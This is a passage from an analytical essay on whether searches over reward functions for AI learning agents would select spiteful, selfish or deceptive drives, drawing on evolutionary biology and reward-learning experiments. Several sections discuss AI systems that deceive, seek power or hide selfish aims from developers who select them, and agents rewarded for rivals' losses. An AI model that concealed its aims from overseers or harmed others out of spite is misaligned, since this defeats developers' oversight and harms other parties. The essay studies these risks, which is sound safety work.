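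In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) let the reward function itself change, again without a score to rank the candidates. His simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, mate and collect coins. Each Ent inherits from its mother a set of weights for rewards such as eating, reproducing and collecting coins, so a set spreads only if the mothers who carry it have offspring. A mother passes on a slightly higher weight for anything that has earned her more reward than expected at her age, and a slightly lower weight for anything that has earned her less.

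The coins were useless, but the Ents began with a weight of 0.3 on collecting them. This did no harm when 10 coins fell every ten seconds. When the rate was held at 50 or more, every population died out because collecting coins left too little time for food and mates. Bailey then raised the supply gradually. All 80 populations with fixed reward weights died out, including those that went on learning. When mothers could adjust the weights, 10 of 12 populations survived the faster increase and 8 of 10 survived the slower one. In the survivors, the weight on coins fell to about 0.04 or below. In another experiment, coins gave the Ents energy and a better chance of reproducing, and the weight rose to its maximum of 1.

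The drive's value thus depended on how many coins there were. An outer loop whose objective counted coins would have kept favouring the drive until an engineer noticed. But survival was not a reliable guide either. A strongly poisonous coin killed all 12 populations exposed to it. When Bailey also allowed body size, lifespan and other inherited traits to evolve, all 12 populations died under the faster increase. Unlike genes, the weights also responded to the mothers' own experience, so the process is only partly natural selection.

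Neither simulation evolved a reward for harming others. As a short calculation shows, whether selection would favour one depends mainly on whether agents are scored relative to one another.

### What harming a rival earns

Suppose $N$ agents compete, and one of them can give up $c$ points to take $d$ points from a rival. The actor's own score falls by $c$. The average score of the other $N-1$ agents falls by $d/(N-1)$, because one of them has lost $d$. Measured against that average, the actor gains

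$$G = \frac{d}{N-1} - c.$$

The table uses $c = 1$ and $d = 50$, the price of a tag in Wang and colleagues' games.

| How the outer loop scores the act | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Against the others' average, $N = 5$ | +11.5 |
| Against the others' average, $N = 50$ | +0.02 |
| Against the others' average, $N = 1000$ | −0.95 |
| The actor's own points | −1 |
| The summed points of a group that includes actor and victim | −51 |

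The act breaks even at $N = 1 + d/c$, which is 51 agents here. Including the actor in the average multiplies $G$ by $(N-1)/N$ without changing its sign.

A large population protects less against agents harming their rivals than the table suggests. If the outer loop copies only the best candidate, the average score hardly matters. Suppose one agent has 200 points, another has 195 and nobody else has more than 140. The second agent can tag the first and win by 194 to 150, however many others there are. Some kinds of harm also reach every rival at once. If an agent gives up one point to foul water that all its rivals use, and each rival loses two, it gains one point relative to its rivals' average, whether it has five rivals or 5,000.

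The discussion so far concerns the score, but agents learn from their reward function. An agent rewarded only for its own points has a direct reason not to tag, since it loses a point with each tag. If its reward also includes every rival's points with a weight of $-w$, a tag is worth $50w - 1$, so any $w$ above 0.02 gives the agent a reason to tag. With only five agents, a relative objective would favour such a weight. An engineer who used the relative score directly as the reward would be setting the weight by hand, because subtracting the average of four rivals' points gives each rival's points a weight of −0.25.

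### Negative relatedness

That weight, $-1/(N-1)$, is also a relatedness. Hamilton pointed out that if the pool of competitors includes the actor, everyone else is slightly less similar to the actor than the pool is on average, because the actor is identical to itself. Let $p$ again be the probability that another agent shares one of the actor's inherited parameters. The same probability for the whole pool is

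$$q = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,p,$$

and the relatedness $(p-q)/(1-q)$ comes to $-1/(N-1)$. Harm is a negative benefit, so putting $b = -d$ into Hamilton's rule gives $d/(N-1) - c > 0$, the same condition as before.

In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) derive this result but object to calling it spite. Biologists judge whether an act helps or harms the actor by how many of the actor's offspring survive. An actor that harms a random rival in a small population loses something at first, but then it or its offspring face less competition. They argue that if the act spreads, it must be because the actor ends up with more surviving offspring, which makes the act selfish. Their example is animals that hold larger territories than they need, which earlier theorists had called spite. In Patel and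 colleagues' version of the model, the favoured territory size is proportional to $1/N$, and it evolves only because the owner's offspring benefit from the reduced competition.

True spite, in their account, requires the actor to pick its victims. Let $Q_1$ be the chance that a victim shares the actor's genes and $Q_2$ the same chance for the bystanders who gain from the victim's loss. Selection favours harm if

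$$-C + \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{1 - Q_2}\,B_1 > 0,$$

where $C$ is the actor's total cost and $B_1$, a negative number, is the effect on the victims. If $Q_1$ is 0.2 and $Q_2$ is 0.6, the relatedness is −1, and any act that takes more from the victims than it costs the actor can spread. This assumes that one individual's loss is always another's gain, which holds in an outer loop with a fixed number of places.

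A reward for rivals' losses would be a spiteful drive whether it targeted random rivals or a different lineage, but the target affects when that drive is likely to emerge. The advantage of harming random rivals disappears as the population grows, whereas harming a different lineage can be advantageous in a population of any size, as long as agents can tell lineages apart and the attacker's relatives take the victims' places.

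The size of the whole population can also be the wrong measure. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argued that local competition, which reduces selection for altruism, favours spite. They also found that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly assumed local competition. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains that more competition between social partners lowers their relatedness, which can then fall below zero.

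*Spite versus Cheats*, a model of bacteria that harm one another, describes this with a number $a$, the share of an individual's competitors that live in its own patch. Applied to the tagging example, with groups of five drawn from a very large population, the gain becomes roughly

$$G = a\,\frac{d}{4} - c = 12.5a - 1.$$

Tagging gives a net benefit once $a$, the share of competition that is local, exceeds 0.08. A program that overwrites the loser of each five-player match with a copy of the winner has $a = 1$, so a tag gains 11.5 even in a population of a million agents.

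*Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) tested the prediction on living bacteria. Spiteful genotypes did better when competition was local than when it was global. They also did better at intermediate relatedness than at high, presumably because a bacterium surrounded by its own kin has few others to harm. This makes the effect of local competition one of the better-supported parts of the theory, although the bacteria inherit their behaviour directly and have no reward function.

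### Ranking without contact

A relative score rewards harming rivals only if an agent can lower their scores. Suppose an outer loop trains agents on 50 reward functions, each in its own copy of a building, and keeps the ten functions whose agents navigate best. The functions compete for ten places, but no agent can affect another. A reward for rivals' losses would therefore have no effect, and its weight would probably drift like any other unused weight.

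Ranking can still favour another drive, risk-seeking. If only the top few candidates survive, a candidate with erratic results has an advantage over a steady one. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a strategy with a 10% chance of scoring 100 and a 90% chance of scoring 0. If only first place counts, it can be a better entry than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth. Macé and colleagues, who wrote about spite for the Center on Long-Term Risk, name risk-seeking as another motive that could worsen conflict between AI systems.

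Oesterheld is mainly concerned with tournaments in which the entrants play each other. He imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player sometimes gets the chance to lower its opponent's score by 100 points, without affecting its own score and without the opponent finding out. A player who wants a high rank would always do this, and would even give up a few points for the chance, while a player who just wants points has no reason to. Oesterheld thinks the problem is small in the simple games that most such tournaments have used, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, but that richer games may offer many.

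He would prefer to pay entrants in proportion to their points, but thinks this is impractical, partly because it would pay people just for entering. Instead he proposes splitting the entrants at random into groups A and B. Each strategy plays every strategy in the other group and none in its own, and the organisers then rank the two groups separately. Entrants don't compete for rank with their opponents, so they gain nothing from an opponent's loss. However, each strategy faces about half as many opponents, so its score is a less precise estimate of its quality. Some academic conferences similarly bar reviewers from judging papers that compete with their own.

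An outer loop could adopt the split with a small code change, provided that it copied a fixed number of candidates from each group. If it instead copied the best candidates from both groups combined, an agent in A would again gain from lowering the score of an agent in B.

Calling an objective absolute can be misleading for the same reason. A program may score each agent on its own points, but if it then copies the top fifth of a population whose members play one another, selection is still relative. Wang and colleagues' individual scoring worked in much this way, although with 50 policies a tag would have gained almost nothing. Selection isn't relative if every candidate that reaches a fixed score can be kept, or if a gradient-based search adjusts each agent's reward function to raise that agent's own score. Tagging lowers that score by a point, so the gradient would push against it even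 in a two-player game, unless the tag brought some other benefit.

### Spite under an absolute score

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance as one remedy for spite. However, they describe four ways training could select for spite, and relative scoring accounts for only part of one of them.

Relative scoring directly rewards harming others. Zero-sum games do the same even without ranking players, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Macé and colleagues would replace such games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method such as debate between AI systems needs a contest.

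A spiteful motive can also raise an agent's own score by changing what other agents expect. Suppose one agent proposes how to share 10 points and another accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. An agent that wants only points should accept an offer of 1. An agent that also gets reward for the losses of anyone who makes it a low offer may refuse anything below 4. Partners who have learned this will offer 4, so the spiteful agent scores four times as much as one that accepts 1, and selection on absolute scores would favour the motive. For this to work, partners must be able to tell which kind of agent they face, through repeated meetings or a visible marker.

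Once partners always offer 4, the agent never has to refuse, so its motive never lowers its reward. Macé and colleagues make a similar point about a strategy that punishes a single betrayal for ever. If the threat works, nobody betrays and the punishment is never used, so selection would not weaken a motive to punish far more harshly than deterrence requires. They suggest removing from training the games in which toughness makes others back down, such as Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

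Their other two routes don't depend on competition in training, so absolute scoring in an outer loop would not prevent either. First, an AI system that learns from human examples may copy people who retaliate when it does them no good, or infer that people value revenge. Second, a motive may generalise badly, as human vengefulness perhaps did. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

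They also consider whether reducing spite could do harm. Rivals might offer worse deals to an AI system that shares human values if they know it won't retaliate out of spite. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know the system's preferences or may already have committed themselves, and they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt. The sharing example suggests that the effect would depend on how well agents can detect one another's motives, since an agent whose partners can't detect its motives gets the same offer whatever they are.

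### Natural selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks made a much broader prediction in 2023. He argued that AI development will meet three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: individuals vary, their traits are heritable, and some variants leave more copies than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Hendrycks expects companies and governments under pressure to beat their rivals to adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he expects those agents to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

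Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, variation comes from small random changes, each individual inherits from a few parents, and nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI developers make large deliberate changes, borrow from one another's systems and decide what to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have often selected them for obedience and low aggression. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, though, because breeders have also selected some breeds for viciousness.

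An evolutionary search over reward functions meets Lewontin's conditions exactly, yet in Wang and colleagues' Cleanup game the shared reward networks came to reward agents for one another's success. Meeting Lewontin's conditions is therefore not enough to predict selfishness, which supports Boudry and Friederich. Hendrycks grants that altruism can evolve among kin or through reciprocity, but thinks advanced AI systems are unlikely to meet the conditions for it. In reward search, an engineer can create kinship by giving several agents the same reward function. This only partly answers his worry, because he is concerned with how AI systems will treat people, and an agent that is generous to agents that share its reward function may still be indifferent to everyone else.

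Domestication is also an imperfect comparison, because a breeder lives with the dog and notices if it bites, while an automated outer loop selects only on a score. In the foraging example, the search produced an aversion to other agents that nobody had asked for. This resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which breeders favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. He distinguished it from methodical selection, in which they aim at a trait.

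Boudry and Friederich reply to a related objection, that modern AI systems are too opaque for anyone to select them deliberately. They point out that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and sometimes produced bad results, such as poisonous potato varieties. They argue that this ignorance still didn't make the selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. This is a good answer as long as somebody tests for harmful traits. If a search keeps only its candidates' scores, nobody is testing for a reward that increases when an agent's rivals lose.

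An intelligent agent might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this worry assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without the developers responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. Relative scoring among interacting agents provides a reason to expect it for spite. An agent that puts a small weight on rivals' losses harms them only when it loses few points by doing so, and a larger weight makes it harm them more often. Each increase in the weight can raise the agent's relative score, so the developers see what looks like steady improvement. They could detect the spite by reading the weights if the reward function is small, or by checking whether the agents' total points are falling.

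Other search methods are less Darwinian. A gradient-based search may have no population. A language model that writes reward functions makes large, informed changes and can combine code from several earlier candidates. Boudry and Friederich think selection is less effective when lineages mix like this. Mixing should also make spite towards other lineages harder to evolve, because a visible marker would soon stop indicating which drives an agent had inherited.

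They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time. Such systems would be like domestic animals gone feral, and selection could favour selfishness and dominance. Abrantes's and Bailey's simulated worlds are closest to this case because nobody in them picks the parents. They are therefore better evidence about such systems than about a search in which a program ranks candidates by an engineer's score.

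### Leaderboards, self-play and markets

Even when an outer loop has an absolute objective, outside incentives can still favour relative performance. Oesterheld notes that if organisers publish the strategies from his split tournament, anyone can rerun them against each other and publish a single ranking. If that ranking brings prestige, entrants again have a reason to submit spiteful strategies. Organisers could release only each group's ranking, or only the gaps between scores. But the gaps might reveal too much, because if both groups contain a strategy that always defects, an observer can use it as a reference point to line up the two groups' scores. Publishing only ranks would hide whether second place was close to first, which researchers would want to know.

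Leaderboards for AI models put similar pressure on developers, who may revise their training objectives to move up. What this selects for depends on the test. If each model attempts a set of mathematics problems alone, a developer can overtake a rival only by getting a better score. If the models bargain or play against one another, a developer may also move up by training a model that lowers the others' results.

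Self-play can bring the pressure back into training. Even if a developer scores an agent only by the points it wins, those points are a relative score in a two-player game with a fixed total. If the game allows tags and the developer counts the margin of victory, then $N = 2$ and a tag gains 49.

Market choice is a slower loop around the developers' own. Customers compare models, and developers keep the objectives and training methods that produced the ones that sell. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Airlines have become much safer while competing for passengers, because passengers, regulators and courts all punish accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In terms of reward search, the buyers' objective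 included safety, and they could observe how well each airline met it.

A market with few suppliers is also a small population. The act that loses almost a full point among a thousand rivals gains 24 points when only three models compete. This matters only if the models interact. Two models that trade or negotiate with each other can harm each other, but two that answer questions for separate customers have no obvious way to do so. A company might hire a bargaining agent that gives up some of its own side's gains to leave the other side much worse off. The agent loses the company money, but if the company's goal is to overtake its two competitors rather than to make a profit, and it is bargaining with one of them, it may decide that the agent is a good negotiator.

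## Selected behaviour and evolved drives

The company can see that its bargaining agent's deals hurt a competitor, but not why the agent makes them. The agent's reward function may include the competitor's losses, or it may reward only the company's market share, and the agent may have learned that such deals increase it. The fourth premise is that selection in the simulation favoured a drive, such as a reward for a competitor's losses, and not only the behaviour.

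Most of the simulations can't support this premise by themselves, because their agents have no reward function. For example, "the robots evolved to deceive" describes only how the robots used their lights. To apply this result to reward search, a forecaster has to work out which reward functions would lead a learning robot to use its lights the same way, and there are usually many.

### Two meanings of altruism and spite

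Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises someone else's. In everyday speech, an altruist is a person who cares about others for their own sake. A parent who loves a child is an altruist in the everyday sense, but raising the child adds to the parent's reproductive success, so the care isn't altruism in the biologist's sense. Conversely, a nanny who works only for the money, but such long hours that she never has children, gives up fitness to help another family reproduce, even though her motive isn't altruistic.

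Spite has the same two meanings. Some bacteria burst and release a toxin that kills competing strains, which can be spiteful in the biologist's sense even though bacteria have no motives. The agent that is rewarded for the losses of anyone who makes it a low offer has a spiteful motive, but a biologist would call its behaviour selfish because the motive gets it better offers.

This gap affects arguments like Hendrycks's that natural selection favours selfish AI. Developers may prefer to copy systems that care about their users. A system's concern for people would then lead to more copies of it, so it could be selfish in the evolutionary sense and altruistic in its motives. Developers might be just as likely to copy a system that only pretends to care, so selection would not determine which kind they get. But pretending requires a system to understand what its developers want and to hide its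 own aims, and developers might remove the selfish systems before any can do this.

### Many reward functions for one behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a researcher can infer about a reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour. If two reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, a researcher can't tell them apart from any number of demonstrations.

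Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a formula that produces any number of such reward functions. They were studying reward shaping, in which an engineer adds extra rewards to guide a learner. Let $r(s,a,s')$ be the original reward when action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$. The new reward is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

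The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, with zero for any state that ends the task. An agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole path, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. No action can change that potential, so the best behaviour stays the same.

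Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a foraging agent can either eat a small meal worth 4 now or walk to a spot beside a rival and eat a large meal worth 5 on the next step. The large meal is better because its discounted value is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The table shows what happens if the spot beside the rival has a potential of 5 or −5 and every other state has a potential of 0.

| Potential beside the rival | Reward for joining the rival | Reward for the large meal | Total, large meal | Total, small meal |
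|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| −5 | −4.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 4 |

With a potential of 5, the agent gets all its reward for joining the rival and none for eating the large meal, so it seems to love company. With a potential of −5, it seems to put up with company for the sake of food. Once fully trained, all three agents walk to the rival, eat the large meal and get the same total reward. Even the apparently sociable agent has no reason to linger, because each extra step beside the rival lowers its reward by 0.5.

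A bonus can change an agent's behaviour if no later penalty cancels it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on Ng and colleagues' paper, describes a bicycle-riding agent that rode in circles because its reward was badly shaped.

Ng and colleagues also proved that their formula is the only addition to a reward function that preserves the best behaviour in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where a researcher already knows some things about how the environment works. But if the agent operates in only one fully known environment, many more reward functions become equivalent. Skalse and colleagues point out that rewards for events that can't happen there can take any value.

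An outer loop may still select one of these equivalent reward functions over another, because it scores agents while they are still learning. In the example, a potential of 5 brings the reward forward by one step, so the agent may find the route to the large meal sooner. If lifetimes are short, the search could select an apparent liking for rivals because it speeds up learning about food. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that shaping rewards are equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Learning eventually erases those estimates, so the apparent liking would not affect an agent that had long enough to learn.

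### The same agent in a world with more food

Rewards that agree in one environment can lead to very different behaviour in another. Suppose that in a simulation with two agents, one item of food appears at each step and exactly one of them gets it. Let $e$ be 1 if the agent eats and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e'$ be the same for its rival, so $e + e' = 1$. Consider the reward functions

$$r_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,e - \lambda\,e',$$

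where $\lambda$ runs from 0, for an agent that gets reward only for eating, to 1, for an agent that only loses reward when its rival eats. Substituting $e' = 1 - e$ gives

$$r_\lambda = e - \lambda.$$

Changing $\lambda$ only adds or subtracts a constant at every step, so the best behaviour for every agent in the family is to get as much food as possible. An agent's behaviour in this world therefore cannot show whether it is hungry or spiteful.

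In a second world, two items appear at each step, one for each agent. An agent moved there from the first world can eat its own item and leave its rival alone, for a reward of $1 - 2\lambda$, or stand over the rival's item so that neither eats, for a reward of 0. It eats if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and blocks its rival if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. In the first world, there was never a case where both agents ate or neither did, so selection could not act on how the reward function treated those outcomes.

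Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by observing the same agent in several environments, as earlier work cited by Skalse and colleagues found. Engineers running an outer loop can do this before they release anything. A modeller who moved Floreano's robots to an arena with plenty of room around the food would learn less, because the robots would keep producing their inherited responses whether or not these still helped. Their behaviour would show how inflexible their networks were without revealing a drive.

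### Thirst, boxes and novelty

To find out which drives selection favours, a researcher has to let selection act on reward functions. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with an agent that needs food and water. The agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ between lifetimes. Its fitness goes up by one each time it eats. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

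Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Agents learned for 75,000 steps. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on food alone penalised thirst. The penalty worked best at 0.04. When being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

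When the agent had just eaten, the same reward function gave it 1.0 if it was thirsty and 0.5 if it wasn't. The higher reward for being thirsty probably means little, because the agent is seldom in either state.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still made opening a box worthwhile, because it gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 at most other times. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life playing with empty boxes and was ready when the food arrived. Under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

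Singh and colleagues later added an experiment in which the best reward was even further from the objective. A bird-like agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can't see until it is on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, and the reward function is

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

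Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The novelty term is 0 when $c$ is 1, 0.5 when $c$ is 2 and 0.9 when $c$ is 10.

With eating as its only reward, the agent ate 1.1 worms on average, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The first agent planned as if only what it could currently see mattered, so it expected food where it had found food before and got stuck. The best reward function had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, and its agent ate 408.7 worms. A forecaster who knew only that the objective counted worms would hardly have guessed that the search would weight novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating.

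These experiments also show how a search could find a spiteful weight for a reason unrelated to rivals. In the experiment with food and water, a reward of zero for every step without food did very poorly, while a small negative reward did much better. The learner's estimates start close to zero, so when ordinary steps bring a negative reward, the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. In the world with one item of food, increasing $\lambda$ lowers the reward at every step in the same way. If the search had no other way to lower the reward, selection could favour a larger $\lambda$ because it improved exploration. The agent might then block its rival after moving to the world with two items.

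### Drives as compensation for limited learners

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the best reward function differs from the designer's objective because real agents have limits. In their first experiment, the agent could see a worm, its food, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it needed to plan eight steps ahead to find a path to the worm.

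When the agent couldn't plan at all, it moved at random and no reward function helped. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, rewarding it for anything besides worms didn't help either. At depths in between, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues expect that with other kinds of limits, too, changing the reward will help most when the learner is moderately limited.

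In other experiments, the agent had different weaknesses. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The first row has the same set-up and weights as the experiment above with the hidden worm, so it isn't an independent replication.

| Learner's weakness | Main drive the search added | Worms as the only reward | Best reward found | Near-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm or remember where it has looked | Seek actions it hasn't taken recently | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
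| Can't tell two squares of a dark room apart | Avoid places it predicts badly | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Doesn't understand that a fan blows it away from the worm | Avoid places it predicts badly | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The aversion to unpredictable places looks a little like fear, although nothing in the dark room can hurt the agent. The agent wastes time there because its model of the room is wrong. The weights the search found for the dark room also worked well in the windy world, and vice versa. A drive can therefore carry over to a new environment if the learner has a similar weakness there.

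Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a reward function other than the designer's objective, so changing the reward helps less as agents improve. Economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argued similarly that if humans fully understood how the world works, wanting as many descendants as possible would lead to more descendants than a taste for food and sex would.

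This suggests that some social drives would disappear in stronger learners. In the foraging example at the start, an agent that could predict which patches were empty would not need an aversion to other agents. A robot that understood what happens when it lights up beside food would keep its light off without any drive to conceal. A better learner may therefore need a deceptive drive less but still deceive whenever that brings food.

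Other social drives should persist even with a stronger learner, because they come from the objective itself. If an outer loop scores a group's total points, even a perfect learner should get reward for its companions' points. If the loop scores agents against their rivals' average, a reward that copies the objective already gives each rival's points a negative weight.

Sorg and colleagues' conjecture also concerns a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to the agent's reward function. Other agents may respond to it, as when they make better offers to an agent with a spiteful motive. Such a drive works as a commitment, which can benefit even a very intelligent agent. Greater intelligence might make the commitment more valuable if it helps partners recognise one another's motives.

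### Long tasks and rare rewards

A learner is strong or weak only in relation to a task. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) state in *Strong Mitigation* that changing the reward helps only agents that are limited with respect to their environment. Planning eight steps ahead is enough for three short corridors but would not be enough for a city. If engineers give stronger learners harder tasks, the learners may stay about as limited as before and benefit just as much from additional drives.

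Objectives that give one score at the end of a long task are especially hard to learn from. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions at each step and scores only if it gets a particular sequence of $k$ actions right. An agent that guesses at random succeeds once in $4^k$ attempts on average, or about once in a million for ten actions. A thousand times as many attempts would only extend the sequences it could manage by about five actions. A reward for each correct step would make the task easy, so an outer loop would select strongly for one.

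This is a good reply to the claim that strong learners need no drives, but the calculation assumes that the agent starts out knowing nothing. A system that has learned from human text may already know that it must find the key before it can open the door, and can then plan the intermediate steps without being rewarded for them. Drives therefore help with long objectives with sparse rewards mainly in situations that the learner's existing knowledge doesn't cover. These drives may be quite different from those that helped the small learners in Singh and colleagues' grids.

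Searching for a reward function also takes computing power that engineers could use for a stronger learner. Bratman and colleagues tested this tradeoff by limiting each agent's processing time per decision. In several simple worlds and in the board game Othello, agents that spent some of this time improving their own reward function did better than agents that spent all of it planning. Engineers may therefore have a reason to search for rewards even when they could use that computing power for more planning, though these tests date from 2012 and used much weaker agents than today's.

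### Kinship written into the reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave learning agents a drive that biologists would recognise. Each agent has a genotype, which is a list of numbers. The similarity $h_{ij}$ of agents $i$ and $j$ is the share of positions at which their lists match. If $P_j$ is what agent $j$ earns in a game, the reward of agent $i$ is

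$$r_i = P_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\,P_j.$$

In their first experiment, Rosseau and colleagues had 64 agents, one for each possible six-bit genotype, play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating takes $c$ from an agent and gives $b$ to its partner. The agents could recognise individual partners but couldn't see their genotypes. They learned to cooperate with partners whose genetic similarity to them was greater than $c/b$, which the researchers describe as a match with Hamilton's rule. When agents were rewarded only for their own earnings, they never cooperated.

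The match follows from the reward formula. Cooperating changes agent $i$'s reward by $h_{ij}b - c$, so any agent that learns to increase this reward will cooperate when $h_{ij}b > c$. The experiment shows that the agents could learn the behaviour their reward function favoured. Like the other kinship designs, it doesn't show that a search would have found the reward function, because Rosseau and colleagues wrote it themselves. They leave evolving populations to future work, and even in the version they describe, genes would mutate while the reward formula stayed the same.

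A search might well find a different formula. Hamilton's rule uses relatedness, which compares a partner with the average competitor, whereas $h$ is the raw similarity between two agents. Across all 64 genotypes, two agents match at half of their positions on average, so a partner with a similarity of 0.5 is no closer than the average competitor and has a relatedness of 0. If cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 3, Rosseau and colleagues' formula rewards helping this partner, since $0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.5$, but selection across the whole population would not favour it.

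For a partner with a similarity of 0.75, relatedness is $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. If agents inherited the weight they place on their partners' earnings, selection would probably favour a weight of about 0.5 for this partner, not 0.75. Researchers could test this by starting the weights at zero, letting them mutate, and copying agents according to what they earned. If the weights settled near relatedness, that would be direct evidence that a search can find a kinship drive.

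### What a trained agent comes to want

An outer loop chooses the reward function, but a trained agent acts on what it learned under that function, so predicting the function correctly is not enough to predict the agent's behaviour. Singh and colleagues distinguish primary reward, which the reward function supplies from the start, from learned value, which attaches to anything that has predicted reward. In the experiment with food and water, the penalty for thirst was the same in every world, but each agent learned a route between two particular corners. If engineers stopped the learning and moved the water, a thirsty agent would still go to the corner where the water used to be.

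An agent can learn to value harm in the same way. Suppose it gets reward only for food, and in training a rival's loss has always brought it food worth 1. If the agent's learned value for the rival's loss is $V$, each new experience changes it by the rule

$$V \leftarrow 0.9\,V + 0.1\,x,$$

where $x$ is the reward that follows. In training, $V$ settles at 1. If rivals' losses stop bringing food, $V$ falls to about 0.1 after 22 more experiences and goes on falling. If the reward function also gave the agent 0.2 for each loss, $V$ would fall only to 0.2 and stay there.

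Psychologists have seen a similar difference in animals. According to Singh and colleagues, an animal that has learned to associate a signal with food loses interest in the signal if food stops following it, but exploring stays rewarding without any such pairing. Researchers could test AI agents for drives this way, by removing the benefit of a behaviour and checking whether the agent gives it up. The test only works while the agent is still learning. If engineers freeze the agent after training, $V$ stays at 1, and the agent may keep seeking its rivals' losses even though its reward function never included them.

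Conversely, an agent with a spiteful reward function may never learn to be spiteful. If it had no chance to harm anyone in training, the spiteful part of its reward function never affected what it learned. If all its rivals in training wore red, it may have learned to value losses for agents in red but not for anyone else.

Let $D$ be the event that the outer loop finds a spiteful drive and $M$ the event that the trained agent has a spiteful motive. Then

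$$\Pr(M) = \Pr(D)\,\Pr(M \mid D) + \big(1 - \Pr(D)\big)\Pr(M \mid \text{not } D).$$

Suppose that 60% of agents with the drive develop the motive, and 10% of agents without it do too. If someone raises their probability of the drive from 30% to 60% because of a simulation, their probability of the motive rises only from 25% to 40%. If another simulation convinces them that the drive is impossible, they should still give the motive a 10% chance. The closer the 60% and 10% figures are to each other, the less we can learn about what an agent will want from predictions about its reward function. None of the experiments on evolved rewards measured either figure.

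## Larger learners and different search spaces

Most of the agents in these experiments on evolved rewards were small, and few of the reward functions had more than a dozen weights. The fifth premise is that the same drives would appear when engineers train much larger learners and choose their own search spaces. Engineers have built large outer loops, but none of the 2025 and 2026 systems discussed below evolved a reward for what happens to other agents in a population of learners. These systems therefore test the premise only indirectly, through the kinds of reward or learning rule they found and how well those worked in other settings.

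### Drives that a search can express

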